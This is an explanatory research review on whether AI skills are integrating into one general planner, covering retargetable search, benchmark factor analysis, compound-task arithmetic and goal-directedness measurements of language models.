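# How to tell whether an AI system's separate skills are merging into one general planner

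## What would it mean for separate skills to become one planner?

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and produces a likely continuation one word-piece at a time. Training sets the parameters using an algorithm called gradient descent, which compares the model's output with a target, shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a vast body of text. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts.

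An agent is an AI system that acts, for example by running code or sending messages. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen contrasts agents with "tool" systems that only compute things for people, and argues that agents will be more capable and worth more money. Many current agents consist of a language model plus a scaffold, ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

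A system's ability can grow by accumulation, as it gains more and better separate skills, or by integration, as those skills come under one shared planning process. The two can look alike from outside. A system that books travel, routes vans and drafts project timelines may have three unrelated skills, or one planning process applied to three kinds of goal. The difference would be clearest on a job that nobody prepared the system for.

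A planner is a process that takes in a goal and returns a course of action chosen for its expected results. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that works in a limited range of situations and doesn't require predicting results, such as "jump when something flies at you" in a video game.

### What counts as a planner

Most of this debate relies on an account of planning from John Wentworth, who researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes finding the planning process inside a trained network and setting its goal by hand. The proposal only makes sense if the network contains what Wentworth calls general-purpose search, a part that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and produces a plan that achieves it. The range need not cover every possible problem, since no feasible method could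 do that. Planning is also only one part of problem-solving, along with gathering information, updating one's picture of the world and carrying out the plan.

Wentworth's usual example is a route-finding program. Given a map, with Los Angeles as the start and Seattle as the destination, it returns a route. If only the destination changes, to Denver, the same program returns a different route. The program is retargetable, meaning it can serve a new goal when only the goal passed to it changes. A memorised list of turns from Los Angeles to Seattle would get a driver to Seattle just as well, but it would not provide a route to Denver.

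The program works on pieces of the route, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento or to San Francisco, rather than writing out thousands of complete routes and picking the shortest. Each piece is a route-finding problem with its own start and end, so the same process can call itself on each one with a new goal. These intermediate goals keep changing even when the final goal is fixed, so retargetability could be useful even to a system with a single fixed purpose. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, makes this point explicitly.

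Efficient planners need specialised heuristics, but Wentworth suggests that a planner can still be general if it produces them by a general method, such as relaxation. The planner drops most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the original. In a maze, a program can ignore the walls. The shortest path to the exit is then a straight line, and its length gives a rough estimate of how far a square is from the exit, so the program explores the squares with low estimates first. A person planning a trip to the grocery store does something similar by first considering only when they have a free hour, then choosing a shop. The method is the same in both cases, though the heuristics have nothing in common. Wentworth adds that such heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance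 is a decent guide between almost any two cities.

Some people would use the word "search" only for methods that list candidate plans and score them. The definition matters here only because it affects what a researcher should look for inside a network. *Searching for Search* points out that a process that works on constraints or on relaxed versions of the problem may never contain anything recognisable as a candidate plan.

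A planner is also a smaller thing than an agent with purposes of its own. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, breaks agency into six traits, each a matter of degree:

- self-awareness, or understanding that one is part of the world and affects it
- planning, or considering a wide range of courses of action, long ones included
- consequentialism, or choosing among them by the value of their outcomes
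- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future
- coherence, or internal unity behind the one plan judged best
- flexibility, or changing the plan as circumstances change

A general-purpose planner gives a system planning and consequentialism, and probably much flexibility. On Ngo's account, even a satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it routes drivers around congestion. A planner need not bring ambitions of any scale, and even an excellent one could depend on people to give it goals. The rest of the system also may not act on its plans.

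### Why training might produce one, and why it might not

Nobody writes a planner into a language model, so training would have to build it. The main reason to expect this is that, when the training tasks are varied, one method that serves them all needs far fewer parameters than a separate method for each. Many different settings of a network's parameters give a low error. A method that needs few parameters leaves the others free to take almost any value, so more settings implement it, and gradient descent is more likely to arrive at one of them. *Searching for Search* makes this argument with chess, where a program that looks ahead through the consequences of moves can be far shorter than the book of openings it replaces. Using the same process to solve subproblems also favors a single planner, because one routine that can be given different goals can replace many fixed ones.

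In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, Thane Ruthenis (2022) imagines how a network that plays platform games might go from separate skills to planning. The network starts with reflexes, such as jumping when a projectile comes. Then the height of the jump starts to vary between levels, so the network has to measure it and adjust its reflexes, which a fixed formula can do. Next, the network has to combine its abilities. On some levels the jump button also fires a weapon, while there are vases to leave unbroken and spikes on the ceiling. Soon there are more combinations than the network could store, and to adjust to a new one it needs an internal measure of how well it is doing. Because experiments in the game can be fatal, it is safer to run them on an internal model of the game. Once that model represents the actual level, the network has a planning loop, in which it can try out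 sequences of moves before making any.

In this account, the reflexes outweigh the planning loop at first. But planning takes the system into unfamiliar situations, where reflexes do badly and planning does well, so further training gives planning increasing weight until it governs the network. Ruthenis labels the account "highly speculative" and says that nobody has observed such a process. It is useful mainly because it describes when memorised responses should stop being enough, which is when there are many rules in too many combinations to store.

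The better objections in the comments on Wentworth's proposal are about how much computation planning would take. One reader observed that a network limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the planning would happen in whatever process proposed them, which could be a mass of specialised heuristics. Wentworth replied that this objection treats all search as guess-and-check, and that relaxation is a general method for producing good proposals.

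Another reader brought up Stockfish, a chess program. Its look-ahead would serve any goal on the board, but much of its speed comes from shortcuts that fit only the goal of winning. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its table of solved endgames and its estimates of who is ahead would be useless. This is a problem for the claim that heuristics depend on the environment and hardly on the goal. The claim holds for roads but not for chess, and nobody knows which of the two office or laboratory work resembles more. The reply in the thread was that systems made of such shortcuts would not be generally intelligent. That may be true, but it doesn't show that training will produce generally intelligent systems instead.

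Another objection to the compactness argument is that search may not be compact in a transformer, the kind of network behind most of today's language models. A transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers to produce each word-piece. *Searching for Search* notes that the layers do not share parameters, so if one pass needs the same routine eight times, training has to build it eight times. Search is therefore not compact within a single pass, and the network may be "a giant bag of heuristics". This objection has weakened since 2022. A model that writes out its working before it answers starts a fresh pass with every word-piece and can read what the earlier passes wrote, so it uses the same parameters repeatedly. Critics also question whether gradient descent prefers short programs in the first place. Common training methods penalise large parameter values, which is not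 obviously the same as preferring short programs.

Ngo takes a position between the two camps. He thinks agency is a set of abilities that training has to select for, so it will not emerge from intelligence alone. A model trained only on text might answer questions that no human can and still have none of the six traits. But training in open-ended environments would select for them, and he expects economic pressure to build systems that work out for themselves how to reach a goal. Developers now train models on long tasks with tools, which is much closer to open-ended training than anything common in 2020.

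Part of the disagreement is about how much of the network is search. Wentworth meant a network that contains search as a subroutine, while his first critic had pictured one that consists entirely of search. After they cleared this up, the critic found the subroutine plausible but still expected it to play a minor role beside heuristics tuned to the training tasks. Integration could therefore be partial, and a network might contain a planner that does only a tenth of its work.

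Some writers think agency arrives at a threshold. Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that general intelligence is all-or-nothing, much as a machine either can or cannot carry out any computation given enough memory. He thinks the mechanism is weak and seldom used when it first forms, and that visible ability jumps later, when the mechanism gains resources and control. Safety tests run before the jump would then be poor evidence about the system after it, and early evidence of integration would be the only warning. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also gives threshold effects as the best guess, but calls this "ultimately just a guess". Others expect planning to take over from heuristics in one domain after another, which fits Ngo's graded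 traits better. In that case, evidence of integration should appear early but be faint and uneven.

### Four designs and one evacuation

Suppose a system is very good at routing deliveries and scheduling building projects, but has never been trained on evacuations. A town on a rising river asks it to plan one. The town has 6,000 people, a fleet of buses, a hospital whose patients need ambulances, and one bridge that can carry 2,000 people an hour. The vehicles need routes and the crews need a timetable, and each must fit the other because every bus on the bridge delays the ones behind it. The system's plan will depend on how its skills work together, and four designs cover most of the possibilities.

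If the skills are separate, the request triggers whichever ones it resembles. The routing skill returns rounds that keep mileage low and bring each bus back to the depot, because those are the marks of a good delivery round. The scheduling skill gives "empty the hospital" a fixed duration, as it would for a construction task like pouring a foundation. Because nothing connects the two skills, the timetable has the patients across the bridge by two o'clock, but the routes don't bring the ambulances to the hospital until four.

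*Separate skills with shared parts.* Here the two skills share language, memory and the town map. Most of the contradictions disappear, since routing writes the ambulances' arrival time into memory and scheduling reads it there. The finished document is consistent and may look like the work of a single planner. But no process in the system would hold back the school buses so that the ambulances get the bridge first, because that would make the bus routes worse to improve the timetable, and each skill optimizes only its own measure. The evidence is harder to interpret for this design than for any other. A better memory would improve both skills at once, and a researcher who looked inside the network would find machinery that both skills use, even though that machinery does no planning.

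*A router that picks among specialists* recognises what kind of work a request calls for and passes each piece to the right specialist. It would split the evacuation into a routing job and a scheduling job, substitute people for parcels, and perhaps send the results back to the specialists if they clash. Ruthenis's 2023 essay describes language models in roughly this way. He suggests that a model can solve a sum containing the made-up variable "vulpnftj" because it has a ready-made arithmetic module with a blank for the variable's name. Broader modules sit above that one, each with its own blanks, up to "do mathematical reasoning". With enough modules, hardly any request falls outside them. In *A Bear Case* (2025) he still held that newer models just had bigger sets of templates. The systems he was writing about were much weaker than today's. Models have completed longer tasks since then,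 but this does not refute him, because having more templates would also let a model complete longer tasks.

In the evacuation example, the router fails at the bridge because a queue that grows with the plan's own traffic is neither a delivery problem nor a building problem. A router chooses based on what the request looks like, while a planner chooses based on what each option would lead to. A router that began to compare likely results before passing on the work would be on its way to becoming a planner, and it would be hard to say exactly when it became one.

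*One planner that every domain calls.* Only this design counts as integration. Given the goal of getting everyone out before the water arrives, the planner first ignores every constraint except the bridge and finds that the crossing alone takes three hours. The bridge is the bottleneck, so the planner schedules it before anything else. Then it calls itself on smaller goals, such as getting the ambulances to the bridge for the first slot and a crew to the hospital early enough to load them. Knowledge about roads and hospital wards may still be stored separately, and the planner may use old delivery heuristics where they help. If the mayor decides to keep the hospital open, only the goal has to change. On ordinary days the same process plans the deliveries and the building work.

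Any of the four can be in the network, in the scaffold or spread across both. A scaffold that makes the model restate its goal, list steps and check each result supplies a planning loop from outside the network. The whole system may then behave like the one-planner design even though the network has only separate skills. Ngo likewise sees no reason why the traits of agency must be in a single network. Researchers who report integration therefore need to say whether they mean the model alone or the model with its scaffold.

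An observation is a sign of integration if it is more likely under integration than under accumulation. A confound is another cause that would produce the same observation. The table lists what to expect from each design, assuming that the planner makes a fair share of the system's decisions, because a weak planner that leaves most decisions to heuristics would be hard to detect from behaviour. Persistence and consistent aims are also weaker signs than they first appear, because a retargetable planner pursues whatever goal it is given. A distraction that replaces the goal will redirect the planner completely, and the same planner will pursue different aims in two settings that supply different goals.

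| Sign | Separate skills | Shared parts | Router | One planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that rise together | Only if training improved each skill | Yes, whenever a shared part improves, on tasks without planning too | Partly, when the choice of specialist improves | Yes, and most closely among planning tasks |
| Use of several skills at once | Poor; the pieces contradict one another | The pieces agree on facts but ignore trade-offs | Good if the task splits cleanly, poor if the pieces interact | Good, including the trade-offs |
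| Transfer from some planning tasks to others | Little or none | Some, through better language or memory | Little between specialists | Broad, even where the tasks look different |
| Success on an unfamiliar kind of task | Rare; the nearest familiar skill takes over | Rare, though the answer may read well | Yes, if existing specialists cover the pieces | Yes, if the system has the relevant facts |
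| Persistence under distraction | Varies from skill to skill | Better wherever memory holds the goal | Fails when the distraction brings in another specialist | Finds a new way to the goal, unless the goal itself changes |
| Consistent aims across settings | Only by coincidence or similar training | Where a shared instruction states the aim | Varies with the specialist | Yes, if each setting supplies the same goal |
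| Shared planning machinery in the network | None; disabling one skill spares the other | Shared language and memory, separate planning | Shared selection, separate planning | Disabling one part harms planning in every domain |

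## Do test scores that rise together point to a single ability?

Scores that rise together are the easiest of these signs to check, because developers and public leaderboards already publish thousands of test results. These tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. For example, a model good at competition mathematics is usually also good at writing code and answering graduate-level biology questions. This pattern looks like integration because, if one process served all these tasks, any improvement to it would raise all the scores together.

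In 1904 Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people, whose scores on very different mental tests rise and fall together. He proposed that a single general intelligence, g, explains it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical claim that a single number summarises the scores well from the causal claim that a single capacity inside the test-taker produces them, which people often confuse.

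Researchers usually check the statistical claim with factor analysis. They model each score as the sum of two parts, one that depends on a hidden quantity common to all the tests (the general factor) and one specific to that test. They then estimate how much of the variance (the spread of scores between test-takers) the general factor explains. A test's loading is its correlation with the general factor.

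Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran such an analysis on 156 language models and 10 benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. A comparison with random data did not support adding a second factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the largest factor explained almost 70% of the variance on a different set of tests, but up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

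These shares are higher than the 40 to 50% typical of people. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found 66% in an earlier sample of 591 models and suggested some mundane reasons for the gap. People get tired and lose concentration, which adds noise to their scores, and the AI tests were probably more alike than the tests psychologists give to people.

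### One number for every model

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses this pattern to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The models don't all have to take the same tests, because the scores of models that took several show how hard each test is relative to the others.

The method comes from the marking of school exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

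expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores change on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on it, and a model with a capability of 150 should score 72%. On a benchmark of the same difficulty with a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has a capability of 150.

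The index is calculated only from benchmark scores, and its formula gives each model one capability value. It would therefore return a single number even for a model whose routing, scheduling and coding skills were unrelated. Because the index assumes a single dimension, it can't be evidence for a single ability. It is still suitable for tracking progress, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, uses the scale to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations.

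### How separate skills can produce a general factor

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that Spearman's data did not require Spearman's explanation (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009, *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*). In Thomson's alternative, the mind has many small, independent abilities and no central one. Each task draws on a random selection of these abilities, so any two tasks will share some by chance.

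Suppose there are 1,000 small abilities, and each varies between models independently of the rest. A routing test and a scheduling test each draw on a separate random set of 600, and a model's score on each test is the total strength of the abilities it uses. About 60% of the abilities in the scheduling test, or 360, will also be in the routing test. Since about 360 of the 600 contributions to each score are the same, the two scores should have a correlation of about 360/600, or 0.6.

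The same reasoning gives the general formula. If two tests draw on shares p and q of N abilities, the variances of their scores are proportional to pN and qN, and the part they have in common is proportional to pqN. The expected correlation is pqN / √(pN × qN), which simplifies to √(pq). Shares of 0.9 and 0.4 therefore also give 0.6.

The same reasoning can reproduce the recent result for language models. If ten tests each drew on three-quarters of the 1,000 small abilities, their scores would correlate at about 0.75, and a factor analysis would find one factor explaining about 75% of the variance. But only about 56 of the abilities would be used in all ten tests, and none of them would have to involve planning.

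Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, conclude that Thomson's model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different things about how the brain works. If so, more scores of the same kind will not show which model is right. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a page of statistical notes, suggests that geometry might distinguish them. A model with fewer factors than tests confines the expected scores to a flat surface within the space of all possible scores, while Thomson's model need not. But real scores contain noise and would not lie exactly on the surface under either model, so the notes offer this only as a suggestion.

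Thomson's model is a version of the design in which separate skills have shared parts. In *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, Willerman and Bailey (1987) argue that he was probably wrong about people, citing evidence that some abilities are independent in anatomy or function. If two scores correlate even though separate parts of the brain produce them, shared parts can't be the reason. The objection has less force for language models, where much of the same network works on every task. Nearly every benchmark also requires a model to read a question, follow instructions and put the answer in the right format.

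Skills could also start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this for human intelligence and called it mutualism. They adapted an equation from ecology for species that benefit one another. In their model, each skill grows towards its own limit, and the other skills add to its growth.

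With two skills, growth stops when each skill's level equals its own limit plus some fraction m of the other skill's level. If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the final levels is 2m / (1 + m²). When m is one-third, the correlation is 0.6, as in Thomson's example, and again there is no central ability. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* notes that the links between skills can be few, weak and one-way and still account for the correlations without any hidden variable.

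There is some evidence for mutualism in people. Kievit and colleagues tested the same people twice in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017). Those who began with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning (a correlation of 0.20), and those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary (0.14). *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) replicated the result in 227 children aged six to eight. The effects are small, but they run in both directions, as mutualism predicts. Learning to write code might likewise improve a language model's logic, and learning logic might improve its code, even if the two skills remained separate.

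### What raises every score at once

Scale is the most obvious confound specific to AI. A larger model trained on more data with more computing power is better at nearly everything, including recall of facts. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that was predictable from parameter count.

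Kearns also argues that the largest factor in these scores, which explained 72% of the shared variance, is mostly a stand-in for size. In Kearns's preferred statistical model, which includes parameter count and lets scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, three factors replace it, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%. But using the S-shaped curve without parameter count gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The comparison therefore shows that the dominance of a single factor can depend on how the analysis assumes scores rise with ability, but it doesn't show that size was behind the large factor.

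Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about model size in *AI Cartography*. They used more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the same leaderboard to estimate a general factor and a separate factor specific to each benchmark. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about one unit in the general factor, but a change of 0.13 or less in five of the six separate factors. The sixth, for a test of broad knowledge, rose by about half a unit. Hardy and colleagues also warn that many entries are modified copies of a few base models. Copies share the strengths of their base model, so the 4,000 entries amount to far fewer independent cases.

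Parameter count is only a rough measure of scale, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in their training. Among the most advanced models, it may not be the right thing to adjust for. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that release date matters more for those models, and that computing power adds little once date is accounted for. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models and five benchmarks, one component explained 90% of the variance at first, and 77% after Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time. All ten correlations between the benchmarks stayed positive, so general improvement in later models doesn't fully explain the pattern.

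What remains could still come from how companies train their models. Developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at, and they train for many of them at once. A new release might include more coding practice, new mathematics problems and better training with tools, which would raise three scores for separate reasons. A company with more money and staff can make more of these improvements than its competitors can in the same month. Training can also affect a particular score directly. In Hardy and colleagues' data, size had almost no effect on the factor specific to an instruction-following test, while training in following instructions was associated with a rise of 1.82.

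Controlling for scale can also remove some of the evidence for integration. If planners form only in large, recent models, then size and release date are part of how integration comes about. A correlation that shrinks after the adjustment is therefore only weak evidence against integration.

Factor analysis describes differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that all of them have to the same degree. If every model in the sample had an equally good planner, the planner would add nothing to the general factor. The factor can also weaken for reasons unrelated to integration. In Krakauer's data, the largest component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length were arriving. It seems unlikely that models became less integrated just as they began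 to work through problems in steps. Perhaps only some of the four had the new training, which improved their mathematics more than their recall. With so few models, the drop could also be due to chance.

### Patterns that would be more telling

A shared planner should help most with planning, so scores in route-finding, timetabling and strategy games should correlate more with one another than with scores in history or chemistry, even among models of similar size and date. Measurement researchers call agreement between tests of the same ability convergent validity, and weaker agreement with tests of other abilities discriminant validity. The knowledge tests would also need to match the planning tests in length and format. Otherwise, a better memory for long texts could raise all the planning scores and be mistaken for a shared planner.

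The available results only come close to this. After Krakauer subtracted the largest component, competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), while most other pairs correlated negatively. Krakauer takes the negative correlations as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. Subtracting a component that weights five tests about equally leaves remainders that nearly add up to zero, which forces their average correlation to about −0.25. The observed average was −0.24. The correlation between mathematics and science was also unstable, falling from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next.

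Haznitrama and colleagues predicted which test scores would rise together. They adapted three tests from neuropsychology and paired each with an existing benchmark that seemed to need the same ability. Scores on a visual pattern-completion test had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, and only 0.09 with the average of the general benchmarks. A shared ability would produce this pattern, but here the ability would be visual reasoning, not planning. The 0.87 is also based on only six models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. The test closest to planning was a search for hidden tokens, in which a model has to use earlier results to choose where to look next. Its correlation with its paired benchmark was 0.43, which could easily be chance with only ten models.

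Even if planning scores clustered firmly, Thomson's explanation could still be right, because planning tasks may share more small abilities, such as estimating durations or keeping track of constraints. The same doubt applies to goal-directedness scores, which measure how far a system uses its abilities towards a given goal and also rank models similarly across tasks. But a cluster that remained after adjusting for size, date and developer would at least rule out the idea that better models are just better at everything.

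## Does the system use its skills fully when one task needs several?

Many benchmarks test one skill at a time, so a model could do well on all of them but fail at a job like the evacuation, which requires coordinating routing and scheduling. Tasks that need several skills at once should reveal more, but success on them can also rise sharply when each separate skill improves slightly.

Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must go right, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about 35% of the time (0.90^10). If it improves to 99% per step, it will complete the task about 90% of the time, even though nothing new connects its skills.

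Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to work out how long a task a model can complete. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, the number of steps it can get through with probability s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), the formula gives about 7 steps when p is 0.9, 69 when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. The research organisation METR has measured exponential growth in the length of software tasks that models can complete. Under this formula, such growth is compatible with smaller and smaller gains in p.

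The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant through the task and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested how models actually behave by giving them a list of words with a number for each, naming one word per turn, and asking for a running total. The task required no planning because the researchers chose every word. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of these made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Planted errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering. In a version with many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and its nearest competitor completed 432. Models can therefore improve greatly at long tasks without getting better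 at planning.

A model can complete more tasks than its multiplied per-step success rates predict without having integrated its skills. Suppose every task has ten steps, and the model gets every step right on the easy half of the tasks but gets each step right only 80% of the time on the hard half. Its average of 90% per step predicts that it will complete about 35% of the tasks, but it completes about 55% because its failures are concentrated in the hard ones.

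The same arithmetic applies to any test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has ten parts, and accuracy on each part rises from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11%, 35% and 100%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Schaeffer and colleagues used this kind of argument in 2023 against claims that large models suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. Exact-match scores jumped, but the probability the models gave to the right word-pieces had been improving smoothly.

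Scoring doesn't explain every jump, however. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already tried partial-credit scores on three tasks, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two multiple-choice exams by the probability a model gave to the correct option, instead of marking answers right or wrong. Performance still began to improve only once the model's error at predicting its training text fell below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also finds that finer scoring smooths some jumps but leaves others. The remaining jumps could come from a new planner, but a model that learned one missing skill would produce them too.

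### Comparing a model with its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, calculate a model's goal-directedness by first testing each ability alone and working out how well the model could do on a larger task if it used them all fully. Then they compare this with what it does:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (achievable return − random return)

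The return is whatever the task rewards, such as the height of a tower. A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that fully uses its measured abilities scores 1. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated those abilities.

In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks have random heights between 5 and 10 cm, so two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. With five blocks to choose from, a model that could measure them perfectly would average 17.5 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15), or 0.6. Another model might measure so badly that it could average only 17 cm at full effort. If its towers also average 16.5 cm, its score is 0.75, so a weak model can still be highly goal-directed.

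To estimate the achievable height, Everitt and colleagues asked the model only to measure the height of one block. It could take any number of readings, each with a random error whose standard deviation was 10% of the block's height. They recorded the errors in its final estimates, then ran 10,000 simulations that added errors of this size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

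Three more tasks use the same blocks. One gives the model the blocks' heights and asks it to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible. The next also requires it to build the towers, while the environment replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last combines everything and withholds the heights, so the model must measure the blocks first. The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 random seeds (different starting conditions) for each task and subtask.

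No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the two tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall could be chance. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Some models did better with skills used at the end of a task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built towers about as well within the larger task as when building was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built worse within the larger task, although they were nearly perfect when they only had to build.

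The models ranked similarly across the four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked roughly the same in a test of whether a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on the two-block task, it built taller towers, but they were still far below the height it could have achieved. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers shorter.

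### What a low score could mean

A planner trying to build a tall tower would take more readings whenever they might change its choice of blocks. Here they often would, because the error in one reading of a 9 cm block has a standard deviation of 0.9 cm, while the average gap between one block and the next tallest among five is only 0.83 cm. Averaging nine readings would cut the standard deviation to 0.3 cm. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure more than once, but it measured each block only once and built a poor pair of towers.

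However, a planner wouldn't measure every block equally. In another run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro read each block once, then took three more readings of each of the two that seemed tallest, and built the best possible tower. It averaged only 2.5 readings per block, but concentrated them on the blocks that mattered most. So taking fewer readings per block doesn't by itself mean a model failed to use a skill. The height of the tower is better evidence, and by that measure most models did fall short.

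The score also can't distinguish a model that doesn't use its skills from one that can't combine them. The subtasks test measuring, listing arrangements, evaluating them, choosing one and building it, but none tests working out how these steps fit together. Everitt and colleagues recognise the problem and report that the models' written reasoning nearly always showed the right approach, although three of the four tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of an agent in a grid world, warns more generally that consistent failure may come from a lack of ability.

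The models may also be stopping early out of habit, since developers may have trained them to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that tends to stop after about ten readings would take ten when it had one block to measure, but only two each when it had five. Such a habit would also carry over from task to task and keep the rankings similar without any shared planner. Everitt and colleagues ruled out conversation length as the main problem, at least for most of the Gemini results. When they led those models through the subtasks one after another in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task. But each subtask came as a new request, so a habit of limiting effort per request could still explain the result. A low score is also weak evidence against integration, because a planner that valued brevity as well as tall towers would stop measuring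 early too.

The four tasks also overlap, since all involve the same kind of blocks and the last contains nearly all the skills in the other three. This overlap accounts for some of the agreement in the rankings, and the researchers themselves would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

The biggest gap is that the results apply to an older kind of model that doesn't reason at length. Everitt and colleagues tried models that do, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. The gap matters because Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning at length changes how models handle long tasks.

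### Teaching a model to combine its skills

If separate skills don't combine by themselves, training might teach a model to combine them. Researchers have studied this mostly with small models and artificial tasks, because that lets them control which skills a model has. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small language models two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit (going back to 0 after 9). All three models learned each operation almost perfectly. If they had been as reliable at each step in a sequence as they were at single operations, they would have solved nearly every problem that mixed the two operations in a sequence of two to four steps. They solved none of the 150 such problems they were given, even with 64 attempts at each.

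Qu then trained the models on mixed sequences with reinforcement learning, rewarding only fully correct solutions. Some versions had first been given 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | No worked examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 6 → 45 | 75 → 99 |
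| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 48 | 55 → 98 | 96 → 99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 5 → 31 | 19 → 87 |

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. Gemma improved without worked examples because, before the training, it could already solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

In the same experiments, some versions of the models were trained on the first operation by itself but on the second only within the 300 worked examples. They could almost never do the second operation on request, but they occasionally used it correctly in a mixed sequence. Reinforcement learning then raised their success on mixed sequences to between 17% and 40%. If larger models behave the same way, testing abilities one at a time, as Everitt and colleagues do, could underestimate what a model can do.

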